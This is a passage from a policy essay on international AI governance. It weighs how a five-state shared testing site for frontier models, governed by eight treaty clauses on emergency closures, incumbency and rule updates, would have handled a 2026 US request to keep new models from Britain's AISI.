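In September 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI, the British testing body, until American agencies had tested them. The draft clauses would not have helped AISI, because it had no share in a joint site and no promise of access, and because the first clause would have preserved the companies' ownership of their models and American jurisdiction over the companies.

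The result would have been different if the United States and Britain had been two of the five members, and the companies had agreed to place each new model at the shared site for all five members to test. The White House could then have asked for an emergency closure, but only for 14 days. A closure starting on September 1, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, would have ended on September 15, nearly four weeks before the press reported that Washington had dropped its request.

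To keep AISI out for longer, the United States would have had to win three more votes and identify a specific harm. The American official's first reason, the security of American systems, might have met the harm requirement if the official had explained how British testing endangered those systems. The second reason, the companies' nationality, would have failed because it is not a harm.

The second clause would have prevented an American habit of testing first from becoming a right to test first. The eighth clause would have made Washington responsible for the companies, so it could not have treated the delay as their own choice. American agencies would also have had to share their conclusions within 60 days, so AISI would have learned something even if the closure was justified.

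The United States would probably have asked for a general national security exception before it accepted any of this. If each member could decide for itself when the exception applied, it would have covered the September request, and the other clauses would have made little difference. A narrower exception could let a government withdraw a model from the site entirely, but not hide it from some members while leaving it available to others. That would protect a state's most serious secrets, but the state's own testers would also lose the use of the site's machines for that model.

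### Why the leading state might refuse

The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity and can test its companies' models at home, so these terms would limit its freedom of action and give it little it doesn't already have. One work in Hatz's review argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If that is right, the United States would lack a strong reason to sign until it feared what other states might do at sites it could not enter.

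Proposals for AI treaties often offer access to chips as an incentive. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only states that accept international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This might persuade most countries to accept safeguards, but not the country whose companies design the chips.

Another option is to offer the leading state a privileged position. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the 35 seats on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology. A shared AI site could give states with advanced AI guaranteed seats on a technical committee without giving them extra votes on closures. The United States might also value a second group of skilled testers. The Straits Times described the October reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. An American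 AI task force had said two days before the reversal was reported that developers must report security incidents. Both are small steps, far short of letting other states vote on access to American models.

The objection is convincing against a treaty that covers American frontier models, but weaker against a site that five mid-sized states build for themselves. Those states could put all eight clauses in their founding agreement without asking the United States, although it could still pressure them from outside because they would need American chips. Each of the five also has a good reason to accept the terms at the start, since none yet knows which member will run the closed hall.

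### Whether a freeze favours incumbents

A rule that preserves existing positions is most useful to whoever has the best one. Critics of the Antarctic Treaty have made this complaint about the seven claimants, and it would be stronger for AI, where the leaders' advantage is already worth a great deal. Some of the work Hatz reviews warns that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

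The draft would lock in less than it seems to, because it protects shares in the machines that members already own, and those machines lose value within years. A member that contributed half the first chips would not automatically own half of the next ones. The second clause also stops an incumbent from using its early lead to demand a larger role later, which helps newcomers most.

The rule would not help a country that could not afford to join. A fairer agreement would let new members buy in at the current value of the hardware, give them one vote from the first day, and set aside some hours to train their engineers. Existing members may resist, because each new vote dilutes their own. The original rule would also come too late at a site where one laboratory had been in charge for years and nobody else could run the tests. Members should require that laboratory to train other members' staff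 before agreeing to preserve its position.

### Keeping up with AI

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely work because the weapons have not changed much. They estimate the cycle for AI at six to 24 months. A treaty that took five years to negotiate could be several generations out of date when it came into force.

The eight clauses avoid part of this problem because they set no limit on a model's size or abilities. For example, guarding a hall earns no right to keep it, whichever chips are inside. The details that will become outdated, such as the list of harms, the inspection methods and the length of a closure, belong in an annex that four of the five members can change. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposals for AI treaties commonly call for regular reviews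 of their technical limits, in one case at least once a year and in another every couple of months.

Reviews can fail if they require everyone's consent. Wasil and colleagues mention accusations that Russia alone blocked updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology. The annex should therefore expire unless the members renew it each year, and the maximum closure should then drop from six months to one month. An operator that wanted long closures would have a reason to help update the rules. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. An inspector's approval of a closure could lapse whenever the laboratory brought in a new model.

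Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that monitoring at known sites can keep working as dangerous projects need fewer chips, since inspectors can check each chip or cut the power. Hidden sites, however, become much harder to find. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A member could follow every rule at the shared site and do its secret work in an ordinary building in its own country.

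The same trend helps the excluded members. If a test that fills a hall today fits on a few racks in five years, they could run it themselves, and the laboratory's control of the hall would matter much less. They would still need to know which test to run and how to interpret it, so the duties to share results and train engineers would probably matter for longer than the limit on reserved hours.
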